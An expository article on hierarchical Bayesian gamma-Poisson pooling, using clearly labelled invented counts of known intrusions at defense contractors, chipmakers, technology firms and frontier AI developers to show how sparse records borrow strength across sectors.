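# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of intrusion rates across defense, semiconductor and technology firms

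## Intrusion rates, firm-years and firms with almost no record

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating the same rate in several related groups at once, so that data from the other groups informs the estimate for a group with little data of its own. Reliability engineers use it to estimate how often equipment fails when each source of records is thin. In computer security, it can help estimate the chance that someone will break into a given frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable of their time, in the next year. There is no good way to estimate this chance directly, but defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms have longer histories as targets, and the method uses those histories to make up for the AI developers' lack of one.

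There are few AI developers to learn from. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. That count is only a rough gauge of how many frontier developers exist. If all 12 qualify and each has four years of relevant history, together they supply 48 company-years, which is very little for estimating the rate of an event that may strike a company once in ten or twenty years.

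### What to count, and over what

A *known intrusion* is a break-in to a firm's own systems that has become public or that someone reported to an authority. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company founded in 2022, disclosed two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The second began at an outside cloud provider, but it counts as an intrusion at Fireworks because the attackers went on to reach the company's development machines. Notion, a customer, announced that the breaches had affected some of its users, but this does not count as an intrusion at Notion because nobody broke into Notion's systems.

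Alerts do not count either. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) used a similar rule for 41 organizations that shared a security provider, counting an intrusion only when analysts had confirmed malware at work on an organization's computers. That count still included many events that no outsider would hear of. A known intrusion must also come to light outside the firm, so the rate of known intrusions understates the rate of all intrusions, by an amount that cannot be determined from the public record. Leslie, Harang and colleagues also warn that an organization's past statistics are often missing or "seriously misleading", for instance because a weaker defender missed some break-ins.

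The unit of exposure is the *firm-year*, one firm observed for one year. Five firms observed for four years each make 20 firm-years, as do 20 firms observed for one year. The *intrusion rate*, written λ, is the expected number of known intrusions per firm-year.

### From a rate to a yearly chance

A rate is an average, and the question is about a probability. The usual bridge between them is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times an event happens when it happens independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of events is m, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

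P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

For one firm over one year, m equals λ. The probability of no intrusion is then e^(−λ), and the probability of at least one, the *annual compromise probability*, is 1 − e^(−λ). At low rates this probability is close to the rate itself, so a rate of 0.05 gives 4.9%. The gap widens as the rate rises, with a rate of 1 giving 63%, because a firm can suffer several intrusions in a year but a probability cannot exceed 100%.

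The formula assumes that the intrusion rate is constant, that one intrusion doesn't change the chance of another, and that all firms in a group share the same rate. Real intrusions don't always fit these assumptions. In May 2026, CNews reported in *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* that a single campaign had reached both the French developer Mistral AI and OpenAI. The attackers had planted credential-stealing code in open-source packages, and one compromised collection, TanStack, gave them access to a developer's device at Mistral and two employees' systems at OpenAI. A tally would count two known intrusions, but because they had one cause, they are weaker evidence of how often attackers get into AI developers than two separate break-ins would be.

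Insurers have the same problem, since a shared cause can produce many claims at once. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) gives each firm a Poisson rate that may change over time and treats ordinary incidents as independent across firms. It models incidents that hit many firms together with a Cox process, in which the rate itself is random. According to the literature review in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), early models of attack arrivals used Poisson processes, and later ones adopted Hawkes processes because attacks come in clusters. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the chance of more events soon after.

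Leslie and colleagues measured part of the misfit by fitting a Poisson model to the intrusion counts of 41 organizations, with 13 terms for observable features such as network traffic and policy violations. The leftover variation was still three times what a Poisson model allows. Poisson intervals therefore tend to be too narrow, and this applies to every interval below.

### The worked example

The following counts are invented. They serve to show the arithmetic, and they say nothing about how often anyone has broken into real firms.

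| Sector | Known intrusions | Firm-years | Rate (λ) | Annual compromise probability | 95% interval for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 12 | 100 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 6.0% to 18.9% |
| Chipmakers | 6 | 100 | 0.06 | 5.8% | 2.2% to 12.2% |
| Large technology firms | 18 | 100 | 0.18 | 16.5% | 10.1% to 24.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.1% to 24.3% |

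The AI developers' row covers five firms over four years. The full row does not suggest that they are the safest of the four sectors, though it would without the last column.

The exact 95% interval contains the expected counts that are compatible with observing one intrusion. If the true expected count over the 20 firm-years were 0.0253, the chance of seeing at least one intrusion would be 2.5%. If it were 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none would be 2.5%. Health statisticians publish these limits as ready-made factors for rare deaths, and the *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* lists 0.02532 and 5.57164 for a single event. Dividing by 20 firm-years gives a rate between 0.0013 and 0.279 intrusions per firm-year, or an annual compromise probability between 0.13% and 24.3%.

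The interval's upper rate is about 220 times its lower rate. At the lower rate, a developer suffers a known intrusion once in nearly 800 years, and at the upper rate about once in three and a half years. The record of one intrusion in 20 firm-years is roughly as probable under either rate. The interval also contains the raw rates of all the other sectors. If AI developers had exactly the rate of the large technology firms, 0.18 per firm-year, we would expect 3.6 intrusions over 20 firm-years, but there would still be one or none about one time in eight.

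Small changes in the count move the estimate a great deal:

| Intrusions in 20 firm-years | Rate | Annual compromise probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.1% to 24.3% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 1.2% to 30.3% |

The sector's estimate is based on one known break-in, and would be zero if the firm had kept it quiet. One more intrusion through a phished employee would double the estimate. A campaign like the one that hit Mistral and OpenAI would add two intrusions in the same month and raise the estimate to 13.9%.

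The US National Center for Health Statistics would not publish a death rate this uncertain. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, describes its rules. Starting with the 2023 data, the center replaces a death rate with an asterisk if the rate is based on fewer than 10 deaths or if its 95% interval is wider than 160% of the rate. The width for the AI developers is about 555%. The chipmakers' rate would also be replaced, because it is based on six events and its interval has a width of 181%. Even 100 firm-years may therefore provide too little data when the event is rare.

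Waiting for more data would take a long time. At a rate of 0.05 intrusions per firm-year, ten intrusions take 200 firm-years on average, which means 40 years for five developers and nearly 17 for twelve. By then, the firms and their attackers would be very different.

### Adding what is known from elsewhere

Bayesian statistics is a formal way to bring in other knowledge. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each possible rate before anyone looks at the counts. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed count under each possible rate. For one intrusion in 20 firm-years, it is 0.37 if the rate is 0.05, 0.27 if the rate is 0.10, and 0.07 if the rate is 0.20. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every rate, and rescaling the results to total 1, gives the *posterior*, the plausibility of each rate given the count.

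For Poisson counts the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. Two parameters, a and b, fix the curve. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². A count of y intrusions in T firm-years has a likelihood proportional to λ^y · e^(−Tλ). The product of the two is proportional to

λ^(a+y−1) · e^(−(b+T)λ)

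which is another gamma curve, with a + y in place of a and b + T in place of b. So the whole update consists of two additions. It also gives the parameters a plain reading, since the prior behaves like a earlier intrusions in b earlier firm-years.

Suppose a security adviser believes, before seeing any count, that AI developers suffer about one intrusion per ten firm-years, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from 20 firm-years of observation. This is a gamma prior with a = 2 and b = 20, and its mean is 0.10. Adding the worked example's one intrusion in 20 firm-years gives a posterior with a = 3 and b = 40, and a mean of 3/40 = 0.075. The annual compromise probability, averaged over the posterior, is 1 − (40/41)³, or 7.1%. Its central 95% interval is 1.5% to 16.5%, considerably narrower than the 0.1% to 24.3% from the count alone.

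The tightening came from the adviser's opinion, though. A second adviser who expects one intrusion per hundred firm-years, and is as confident as a hundred firm-years of data would make her, starts from a = 1 and b = 100 and ends at 2/120, or 0.017. The two advisers' estimates from the same data differ by a factor of more than four. With the defense contractors' 12 intrusions in 100 firm-years, they would end at 0.117 and 0.065, less than a factor of two apart. When the record is short, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the prior needs a better source than a guess.

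The gamma distribution can also describe how true rates vary across a population of firms, each of which produces Poisson counts at its own rate. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which Leslie and colleagues tested against the Poisson. With enough spread among the rates, the excess variation in their data disappeared (the ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.01), although the negative binomial fitted their two largest counts badly. A population of firms with different rates is also the natural source of a prior.

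### One rate for everyone, or a rate for each

*Complete pooling* gives all the sectors a single rate. In the worked example there are 37 intrusions in 320 firm-years, a rate of 0.116, so every firm gets an annual compromise probability of 10.9%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 14.7%. This interval is narrow for the AI developers because 300 of the 320 firm-years, and 36 of the 37 intrusions, come from companies that do not train frontier models. It is right only if AI developers have exactly the same rate as the other firms, and their own record could not establish that.

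The invented counts are some evidence against a common rate. Over equal exposure, large technology firms had 18 intrusions and chipmakers had 6. If their rates were equal, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The split is less surprising than that figure implies, because these sectors have the highest and lowest observed rates among those with a long record. Real data also show differences between sectors. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which models cyber events with Poisson rates that depend on the kind of business, finds extortion and accidental disclosure less frequent in finance than in healthcare. In the example, complete pooling would overstate the intrusion rate for chipmakers and understate it for technology firms, and more years of data would not correct either error.

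*No pooling* estimates each sector only from its own record. This does little harm to the sectors with 100 firm-years, but it gives the AI developers an estimate of 4.9% with an interval from almost zero to nearly 25%. Applied to single companies, it gives absurd results. The four developers with no intrusions in four years get a probability of zero, while the fifth, with one intrusion in four years, gets 22%. Few security officers would believe either number about their own firm, because they know something about how often attackers get into similar companies, which this method cannot use.

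*Partial pooling* places each sector's estimate between that sector's own rate and a common rate, and the data partly determine how close it is to the common rate.

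## How partial pooling works and what sets the amount borrowed

A hierarchical model has two levels. At the lower level, each sector has its own intrusion rate, which produces that sector's count of known intrusions. At the upper level, a single distribution describes how the rates differ across sectors. Dardeno, Worden and colleagues (2023), in *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions*, fitted such a model to vibration data from four helicopter blades. They included plenty of data from two blades but too little from the other two to trace the resonance peaks, so that estimates for the sparse blades could draw on data from the well-measured ones. Frontier AI developers resemble the sparse blades, with 20 firm-years of data against 100 for each of the other sectors, but the four sectors, unlike the blades, are not nominally identical.

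### The model and the shrinkage weight

For counts of intrusions the usual choice is a gamma distribution at the upper level and a Poisson distribution at the lower one:

λ ~ Gamma(α, β)

y ~ Poisson(E · λ)

The tilde means "is a random draw from". Each sector has a rate λ and y known intrusions over E firm-years. The gamma curve, which described one person's opinion about one rate in the security adviser example, here describes a population of sector rates with mean α/β and variance α/β². The square root of that variance is the *between-sector spread*.

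The update works as it did for the adviser and gives a gamma curve with parameters α + y and β + E. The proof in *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) keeps the count and the exposure apart because the count changes only the power of λ and the exposure changes only the exponential. The sector's estimated rate is the mean of the new curve:

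(α + y) / (β + E)

A little algebra turns this into a weighted average of the common mean and the sector's own rate:

[β / (β + E)] · (α/β) + [E / (β + E)] · (y/E)

The first bracket is the *shrinkage weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the common mean. Because β adds to E in the denominator, it is also an amount of exposure, measured in firm-years. If β is 50, the common mean counts for as much as 50 firm-years of a sector's own record. Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) note in *Rgbp*, a paper on software for models of this kind, that a group takes more than half of its estimate from the common mean when β exceeds its own exposure.

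The weight does not depend on how many intrusions the sector had. The estimate for a sector with no intrusions in 20 firm-years moves toward the common mean by the same proportion as the estimate for a sector with five, and it stays above zero as long as the common mean does. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) applies a related model to crime rates in towns and shows the same pattern, with the estimates for smaller towns moving further from their own rates toward the common one.

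### Estimating α and β

The adviser guessed α and β. A hierarchical model estimates them from the other sectors, most simply by choosing values that match the mean and variance of the observed rates. The counts in the worked example are still invented, so the numbers below only illustrate the arithmetic.

The three sectors with long records have observed rates of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.12. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 0.0036 and 0.0036. Their sum divided by two (one less than the number of sectors) gives a variance of 0.0036.

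Some of that variance is due to chance, since three sectors with the same true rate would still show different counts. For a Poisson count, the chance variance of an observed rate is the true rate divided by the firm-years, here 0.12/100 = 0.0012. Subtracting it leaves 0.0024 as the estimated variance of the true rates. A gamma distribution has mean α/β and variance α/β², so β is the mean divided by the variance, 0.12/0.0024 = 50, and α = 0.12 × 50 = 6. The population of sector rates is then Gamma(6, 50).

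The AI developers' record plays no part in this calculation, so their single intrusion enters the estimate only once. Their rate is (6 + 1)/(50 + 20) = 7/70, or 0.10 per firm-year, with a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.187. Averaged over the whole posterior, the annual compromise probability is 1 − (70/71)⁷, about 9.5%. The same steps give the other sectors:

| Sector | Own rate | Weight on common mean | Pooled rate | Annual compromise probability | 95% interval for that probability |
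|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 0.12 | 33% | 0.12 | 11.3% | 6.9% to 16.6% |
| Chipmakers | 0.06 | 33% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 4.0% to 12.3% |
| Large technology firms | 0.18 | 33% | 0.16 | 14.7% | 9.7% to 20.6% |
| Frontier AI developers | 0.05 | 71% | 0.10 | 9.5% | 3.9% to 17.0% |

The rates for chipmakers and technology firms each move a third of the way toward the middle, and the rate for defense contractors doesn't change because it was already in the middle. The AI developers' rate doubles, and their interval narrows from 0.1% to 24.3%, based on their own record alone, to 3.9% to 17.0%. The lower end changes far more in relative terms, because one intrusion in 20 firm-years could not rule out a rate near zero, and the other sectors make such a rate look implausible.

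These intervals are too narrow because they treat 6 and 50 as exact. They also depend on a common mean estimated from only three sectors, with a standard error of about 0.035. Lowering or raising that mean by one standard error, with β still at 50, changes the AI developers' rate to 0.075 or 0.125.

### The same formula in insurance

Actuaries have used this weighting for decades under the name *credibility*. To set the premium for a client with a short claims history, an insurer gives the client's own claims a weight Z and the average of similar clients a weight 1 − Z. In the version that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann worked out in the 1960s, Z = E/(E + k), where E is the client's exposure and k is the chance variance of one unit of exposure divided by the variance of the true rates. For gamma-Poisson counts, the chance variance is α/β and the variance of the true rates is α/β², so k equals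 β and Z is one minus the shrinkage weight.

In the worked example, the AI developers' own record has a credibility of 20/70, or 29%. Credibility would reach 50% after 50 firm-years, which would take the five firms six more years. It would reach 90% after 450 firm-years, which would take them 90 years in total.

Insurers that write new kinds of cover face the same shortage of history. Haines, Goold and Shoun (2025), in *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk*, use industry-wide records to set the priors for individual insurance programs, some of which have very little data of their own. For cyber insurance, even the industry's records are sparse. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, point out that computer scientists built most of the incident databases to improve system safety, so the databases are poorly suited to pricing, and that any dataset would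 soon be out of date. They therefore combine a mixed Poisson model of claim frequency with expert judgment.

### Does it predict better?

The case for partial pooling is that it forecasts better than using one rate for all firms or a separate rate for each. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, tested this on simulated airline routes with very few bookings, which pose the same statistical problem as firms with very few intrusions. He simulated 400 routes with different underlying rates, gave each method 14 days of data, and scored its forecasts for the next 28 days by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. With an average of 0.15 requests per unit of exposure, partial pooling scored 0.525, compared with 0.585 for one rate for all routes and 0.731 for a separate rate for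 each route.

Separate estimation did worst because many routes had no bookings in the 14 days, and an estimated rate of zero gives any later booking a probability of zero. Separate estimates for the four AI developers without an intrusion in the worked example would have the same problem.

The test favored the method, though. Gudavadze drew the routes' rates from a gamma distribution, as the method assumes, and there were 400 routes from which to estimate α and β, compared with three sectors in the worked example.

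### The spread governs the result

The shrinkage weight is β/(β + E), where β is the common mean divided by the variance of the true rates, so the spread between sectors determines how much a sector borrows. If sectors have nearly equal rates, the variance is small, β is large, and the AI developers' estimate is close to the common mean. If sectors differ a great deal, β is small and the estimate stays near the AI developers' own rate. The table holds the common mean at 0.12 and changes only β. Its last column gives the probability of the three long records under each β, relative to their probability under the β that fits them best.

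| β | Between-sector spread | Weight on common mean | AI developers' rate | Annual compromise probability | 95% interval for that probability | Relative fit of the three long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110 | 33% | 0.073 | 7.0% | 1.0% to 17.9% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 71% | 0.100 | 9.5% | 3.9% to 17.0% | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 91% | 0.114 | 10.7% | 7.1% to 15.0% | 0.91 |

The annual compromise probability rises from 7.0% to 10.7%. The lower end of the interval rises much more, from 1.0% to 7.1%, so the claim that AI developers are at least moderately likely to suffer a break-in depends on the spread being small.

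The estimate always lies between the sector's own rate, 0.05, and the common mean, 0.12, which are fairly close in this case. If the developers had had no recorded intrusions and the common mean had been 0.5, the same change in β would have moved their estimated rate from about 0.17 to about 0.45.

### Three sectors barely fix the spread

The three sectors' records are almost equally probable whether β is 50 or 200, although the implied spreads differ by a factor of two. Even a spread of zero, which is complete pooling, has a relative fit of 0.61. The estimate of β also depends on the method. Gudavadze uses maximum marginal likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. In the worked example, this method gives a β of about 90, compared with 50 from matching variances, and the AI developers' rate becomes 0.107. Much of the gap arises because matching variances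 divides the squared distances by two. Dividing by three, the number of sectors, halves the estimated variance of the true rates and doubles β to 100.

A test of equal rates is no more decisive. If all three sectors had the same rate, we would expect 12 intrusions in each. The squared differences between the observed counts and 12, each divided by 12, add up to 6. If the rates were equal, a total of at least 6 would occur about 5% of the time. Many researchers would call this borderline evidence that the rates differ, and it gives little information about how much they differ.

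The standard 95% interval for the variance of the observed rates, which assumes a normal distribution, runs from about 0.001 to 0.14. Its lower end is below the 0.0012 that chance alone would produce, so it allows a true spread of zero, which would give the AI developers a rate of 0.12. At its upper end, β is below 1 and the developers' estimate is 0.053, almost exactly their own rate. The interval therefore allows nearly every answer the formula can give. A normal distribution is a crude approximation for rates that cannot fall below zero, but the interval is this wide because there are only three sectors. With three groups, the upper end of such an interval is 146 times the lower end, compared with 7 times for ten groups and under 3 times for thirty.

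The estimated spread can also be too low or too high. It is too low when the subtraction removes a real spread. If the true rates did come from Gamma(6, 50), then by the same normal approximation the observed variance would still fall below the chance variance in roughly 28% of cases, and the analyst would set the spread to zero and pool completely. The estimate can be too high because the chance variance may be larger than the Poisson formula allows. Among the 41 organizations that Leslie and colleagues studied, the leftover variation was three times the Poisson amount. That factor describes single organizations and may not carry over to totals for whole sectors. If it did, the chance variance in the worked example would be 0.0036, which equals the observed variance, and the estimated spread would again be zero.

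Gudavadze measures the excess variation left after fitting the model and widens the forecasts to match. When he simulated strongly overdispersed data, this improved the score from 0.552 to 0.529. The wider forecasts reflect the uncertainty better, but an analyst cannot use this method to determine whether three sector totals differ because the sectors have different intrusion rates or because intrusions come in bursts.

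Having more groups does solve the problem. In simulations for *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016), the estimators that learned α and β from the data approached the performance of an ideal estimator as the number of groups grew. However, in one simulation, groups with short records had true rates averaging five times those of groups with long records. Once there were more than 100 groups, a more flexible estimator clearly beat even the ideal version of the standard one, because the standard model assumes that the length of a record is unrelated to the rate. Whether this assumption holds for AI developers is a question of exchangeability, which can't be answered by any formula for the weight.

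### A prior on the spread

The estimate of 0.10 assumes that β is known to be 50. A fully Bayesian analysis instead treats the spread as unknown. It starts with a prior for the spread, calculates how well each possible spread fits the counts, and averages the resulting estimates, weighting each by the prior times the fit.

A simplified version of the model allows only three spreads, with β equal to 10, 50 or 200, and fixes the common mean at 0.12. Each value of β has a prior probability of one third. The counts from all four sectors change these probabilities to 12%, 45% and 43%. The AI developers' estimates under the three values are 0.073, 0.100 and 0.114, and their average with those weights is 0.103. The developers' own count barely changes the weights, because one intrusion in 20 firm-years has a probability between 0.21 and 0.23 under all three values. A prior with 80% on β = 10 and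 10% on each of the others would have given an average of 0.089, and one with 80% on β = 200 would have given 0.111.

A full analysis uses a continuous prior, and statisticians have debated its shape for years. Most of this debate concerns models with normal distributions at both levels, so it applies to gamma-Poisson counts only by analogy.

The traditional prior for the variance is an *inverse-gamma* distribution, which makes the algebra convenient, but its density falls to zero as the spread approaches zero. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, argue that the prior should not rule out a spread of zero, because the data do not. A prior that does so pushes the estimated spread upward, and the distortion is worst where the true spread is small and pooling would help most. In the worked example, the data do not rule out a spread of zero, which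 has 61% of the best possible fit.

Polson and Scott, building on work by Andrew Gelman, recommend the *half-Cauchy* distribution, the right half of a bell-like curve centered on zero, with a heavy tail that leaves room for very large spreads. A *half-normal* distribution is the right half of an ordinary bell curve, and its tail falls off much faster. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, compare the two after scaling both to a median spread of 1. The half-normal then puts 95% of its probability below 2.9, and the half-Cauchy below 12.7. Röver and colleagues recommend both families, along with the half-Student-t that lies between them, and advise against the inverse-gamma. One reason is that analysts adopted the inverse-gamma from a simpler problem, in which two unequal observations prove that the variance is positive,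 whereas in a hierarchical model unequal observations are compatible with a spread of zero.

For the worked example it is convenient to measure the spread on a logarithmic scale, as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the sector rates. Gamma(6, 50) has a spread of 0.43 on this scale, which means that a sector typically differs from the middle by a factor of about one and a half. The following estimates average over all possible spreads, again with the common mean at 0.12:

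| Prior for the spread | Median of the prior | Prior probability of a spread below 0.3 | AI developers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.105 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 0.67 | 24% | 0.099 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | 0.34 | 46% | 0.106 |
| Inverse-gamma (½, ½) on the variance | 1.48 | under 0.1% | 0.084 |

The three long records fit best with a spread of about 0.3. The inverse-gamma prior, with the parameters from Polson and Scott's illustration, puts a probability of less than 0.001 on any smaller spread, so it pulls the developers' estimate down toward their own rate. The prior's shape accounts for little of this, because an inverse-gamma prior rescaled to have the same median as the first half-normal gives an estimate of about 0.106, nearly the same as the others. Röver and colleagues likewise report from experience that small differences in shape rarely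 matter, but that the range of spreads containing most of the probability matters a great deal. An analyst defending a prior for intrusion rates should therefore focus on how many times higher the rate in one sector could plausibly be than in another.

The annual compromise probability stays between about 8% and 10% under all these priors. The prior for the spread adds less uncertainty here than the common mean, which can move the rate from 0.075 to 0.125 within one standard error.

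A flat prior, which treats every spread as equally plausible, can fail outright with few groups because the plausibilities add up to infinity and no average exists. Röver and colleagues note that in their model a flat prior on the spread needs at least three studies. The software by Tak and colleagues places a flat prior on 1/β. For Poisson counts, it needs at least two groups with an intrusion, and the analyst must already know the common mean. They write that the software "cannot yet give reliable results" when the mean is unknown, so it does not support an analysis of three sectors with an unknown mean.

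### Evidence from very small meta-analyses

Medical statisticians have studied the problem of having few groups closely, because a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies of one treatment, often has only two or three studies. The studies correspond to sectors, and the spread is how much the treatment's true effect varies between studies.

Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, ran 15,000 simulations for each of a range of settings with two studies. The standard method, which the worked example also uses, estimates the spread by subtracting chance variance from observed variance and replacing negative results with zero. When the true spread was 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which they class as substantial, this method returned zero 29% of the time with 100 patients per study and 47% of the time with 25.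 The estimate was also zero in four of five real examples from rare diseases, where they had reason to expect differences between the studies.

When the spread between trials is estimated as zero, the trials are fully pooled and the interval is too narrow. The usual correction replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution that has one degree of freedom, which makes the interval far too wide. Two trials of a drug that prevents rejection of transplanted livers in children both found a significant effect, yet the corrected interval for the odds ratio (how much the drug multiplies the odds of rejection) ran from 0 to 129. Bayesian intervals with half-normal priors on the spread were between these two in width, and they covered the true value about as often as they should when the true spread was plausible under the prior. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, coverage was reasonable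 up to a spread of 0.5 and dropped considerably beyond it.

Röver and colleagues worked through examples with two to five studies, and in several of them the posterior for the spread between studies was nearly the same as the prior. The two trials of the transplant drug were compatible with anything from identical effects to a spread of 10 or 20, so nearly all the information about the spread came from the half-normal prior. Someone who pools three sectors should expect the prior to have a similar influence, and should publish the estimate under several priors.

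Past records of how much such groups differed can help estimate the spread between them. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, advise that prior information about the spread is sometimes necessary with fewer than about ten studies. They fitted a half-normal distribution to the spreads in 40 past meta-analyses, covering 131 studies, and predicted a median spread of 0.14 for a new one, with a 5% chance of more than 0.46. The equivalent for intrusions would be a collection of past comparisons between industries, ideally using the same definition of an intrusion. The medical figures can't be used for intrusions, because differences in a drug's effect between trials have no bearing on differences in intrusion rates between industries.

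Both papers by Röver and his coauthors treat too large a spread as the safer error, since it leads to less pooling and wider intervals. For AI developers, this is true of the upper limit but not of the central estimate. When β falls from 200 to 10, the upper limit of the annual compromise probability rises from 15.0% to 17.9%, but the central estimate drops from 10.7% to 7.0% because the developers' own record is better than the common mean. An exaggerated spread would therefore make the firms look safer to a planner who budgets for the central estimate.

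### Firms within sectors

So far each sector has had one rate, but a board or regulator usually wants a number for one company. A quick way to get one is to apply Gamma(6, 50) directly to individual firms. An AI developer with one intrusion in four years then gets a rate of (6 + 1)/(50 + 4), or 0.130 a year, and one with none gets 6/54, or 0.111. The annual compromise probabilities are 12.1% and 10.4%, far more sensible than the 22% and 0% from the firms' own records alone.

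This approach has two problems. Gamma(6, 50) describes how sectors differ, and firms within a sector may differ by much more or much less. It also moves each firm's estimate toward 0.12, the mean of the other three sectors, and ignores the data from the other four AI developers. As a result, the five firms' estimated rates average 0.115, although the estimate for their sector is 0.10.

A model with three levels removes both faults. Sector means come from one gamma distribution, as before. Each firm's rate then comes from a second gamma distribution centered on its sector's mean m, with parameters c · m and c. The new quantity c works as β does, but inside the sector: a large c means that the sector's firms are much alike. For a firm with y intrusions in four years the estimate is

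(c · m + y) / (c + 4)

With the AI developers' mean held at m = 0.10, the results depend on c as follows:

| c | Rate for a firm with one intrusion in four years | Rate for a firm with none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

At c = 5, one break-in triples a firm's estimated rate, while at c = 100 it barely changes it. A complete analysis would estimate m and c together with the other unknowns. The sector's total would then provide a little less information about m than the two-level model assumed, because the total depends partly on which firms happen to be in the sector.

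The invented totals are not enough to estimate c. Twelve intrusions in 100 firm-years of defense contracting could be twelve firms with one intrusion each or one firm with twelve, and one case implies a large c and the other a small one. Estimating c requires counts for each firm. These can give a fairly good estimate of the variation among firms, because a sector may contain dozens of them, but they help much less in estimating the variation between sectors. Data on a hundred more defense contractors would sharpen the estimate for defense, but there would still be only three sectors from which to judge how much a fourth might differ.

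## What exchangeability means and when it fails

The pooled rate of 0.10 for AI developers in the worked example depends on the assumption that their rate comes from the same distribution as the rates of defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms. This assumption rests on *exchangeability*, the judgment that, before seeing the counts, swapping the sectors' labels would not change what one believes about their rates. Neither the example's invented counts nor real ones could justify the assumption.

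### The definition

Let λ₁ to λ₄ be the four sectors' rates, and let p(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄) be the prior plausibility of any complete set of values for them. The rates are exchangeable if

p(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄) = p(λ_π(1), λ_π(2), λ_π(3), λ_π(4))

for every permutation π, meaning every way of reordering the numbers 1 to 4. There are 24 such orders. Take an analyst who gives some plausibility to rates of 0.05 for defense, 0.10 for chipmakers, 0.15 for technology firms and 0.20 for AI developers. She must give the same plausibility to each of the 23 other ways of assigning those four numbers to the sectors.

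Lindley and Smith (1972), whose *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* built hierarchical models on exchangeability, point out that the condition applies to pairs and triples of rates as well as single rates. An analyst might expect the same rate in every sector but believe that the rates for chipmakers and technology firms rise and fall together because the two sectors share suppliers. The chipmakers' rate is then a better guide to the technology firms' rate than to the defense contractors', so the sector labels matter and the rates are not exchangeable.

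Exchangeability applies to the intrusion rates, not the counts, so it doesn't matter that the AI developers have 20 firm-years of data and the others 100, unless the length of a record is evidence about the rate.

### From symmetry to a common distribution

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in the 1930s that this symmetry has a strong consequence. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, illustrate it with tosses of a thumb tack, where 1 means that the tack lands point up and 0 that it does not. Someone who thinks that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, however many tosses there might be, must hold beliefs of the form

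p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dQ(θ)

where s is the number of tosses that landed point up. It is as if the tack had a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing point up, the tosses were independent given θ, and Q described the person's uncertainty about θ.

In the proof, the n tosses are part of a much longer run of N tosses. If order is irrelevant, every arrangement of a given number of 1s in that run is equally probable. The n tosses are therefore like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, some marked 1 and the rest 0. As N grows, returning each ball to the urn makes less and less difference, and in the limit the draws are independent. The only remaining unknown is the share of balls marked 1, which is θ.

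Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the result beyond zeros and ones in 1955, and Lindley and Smith apply it to unknown parameters such as rates. For the four sectors it gives

p(λ₁, …, λ₄) = ∫ p(λ₁ | φ) · p(λ₂ | φ) · p(λ₃ | φ) · p(λ₄ | φ) dQ(φ)

so the rates behave like independent draws from one distribution whose parameters φ are unknown. In the gamma-Poisson model, φ is the pair α and β. The theorem does not require a gamma distribution, which is a separate choice made for convenience.

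This form explains how data on defense contractors can be informative about AI developers. Suppose an analyst has narrowed the common distribution to two equally plausible candidates, Gamma(6, 50) with a mean of 0.12 and Gamma(6, 20) with a mean of 0.30. Before seeing any counts, she expects a rate of 0.21 for AI developers. The defense contractors' 12 intrusions in 100 firm-years are 4.4 times as probable under the first candidate, so its probability rises from 50% to 81%. Her expected rate for AI developers falls to 0.153, without any data on AI developers. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) describes all statistical inference as a step from a population to a new individual that exchangeability can justify.

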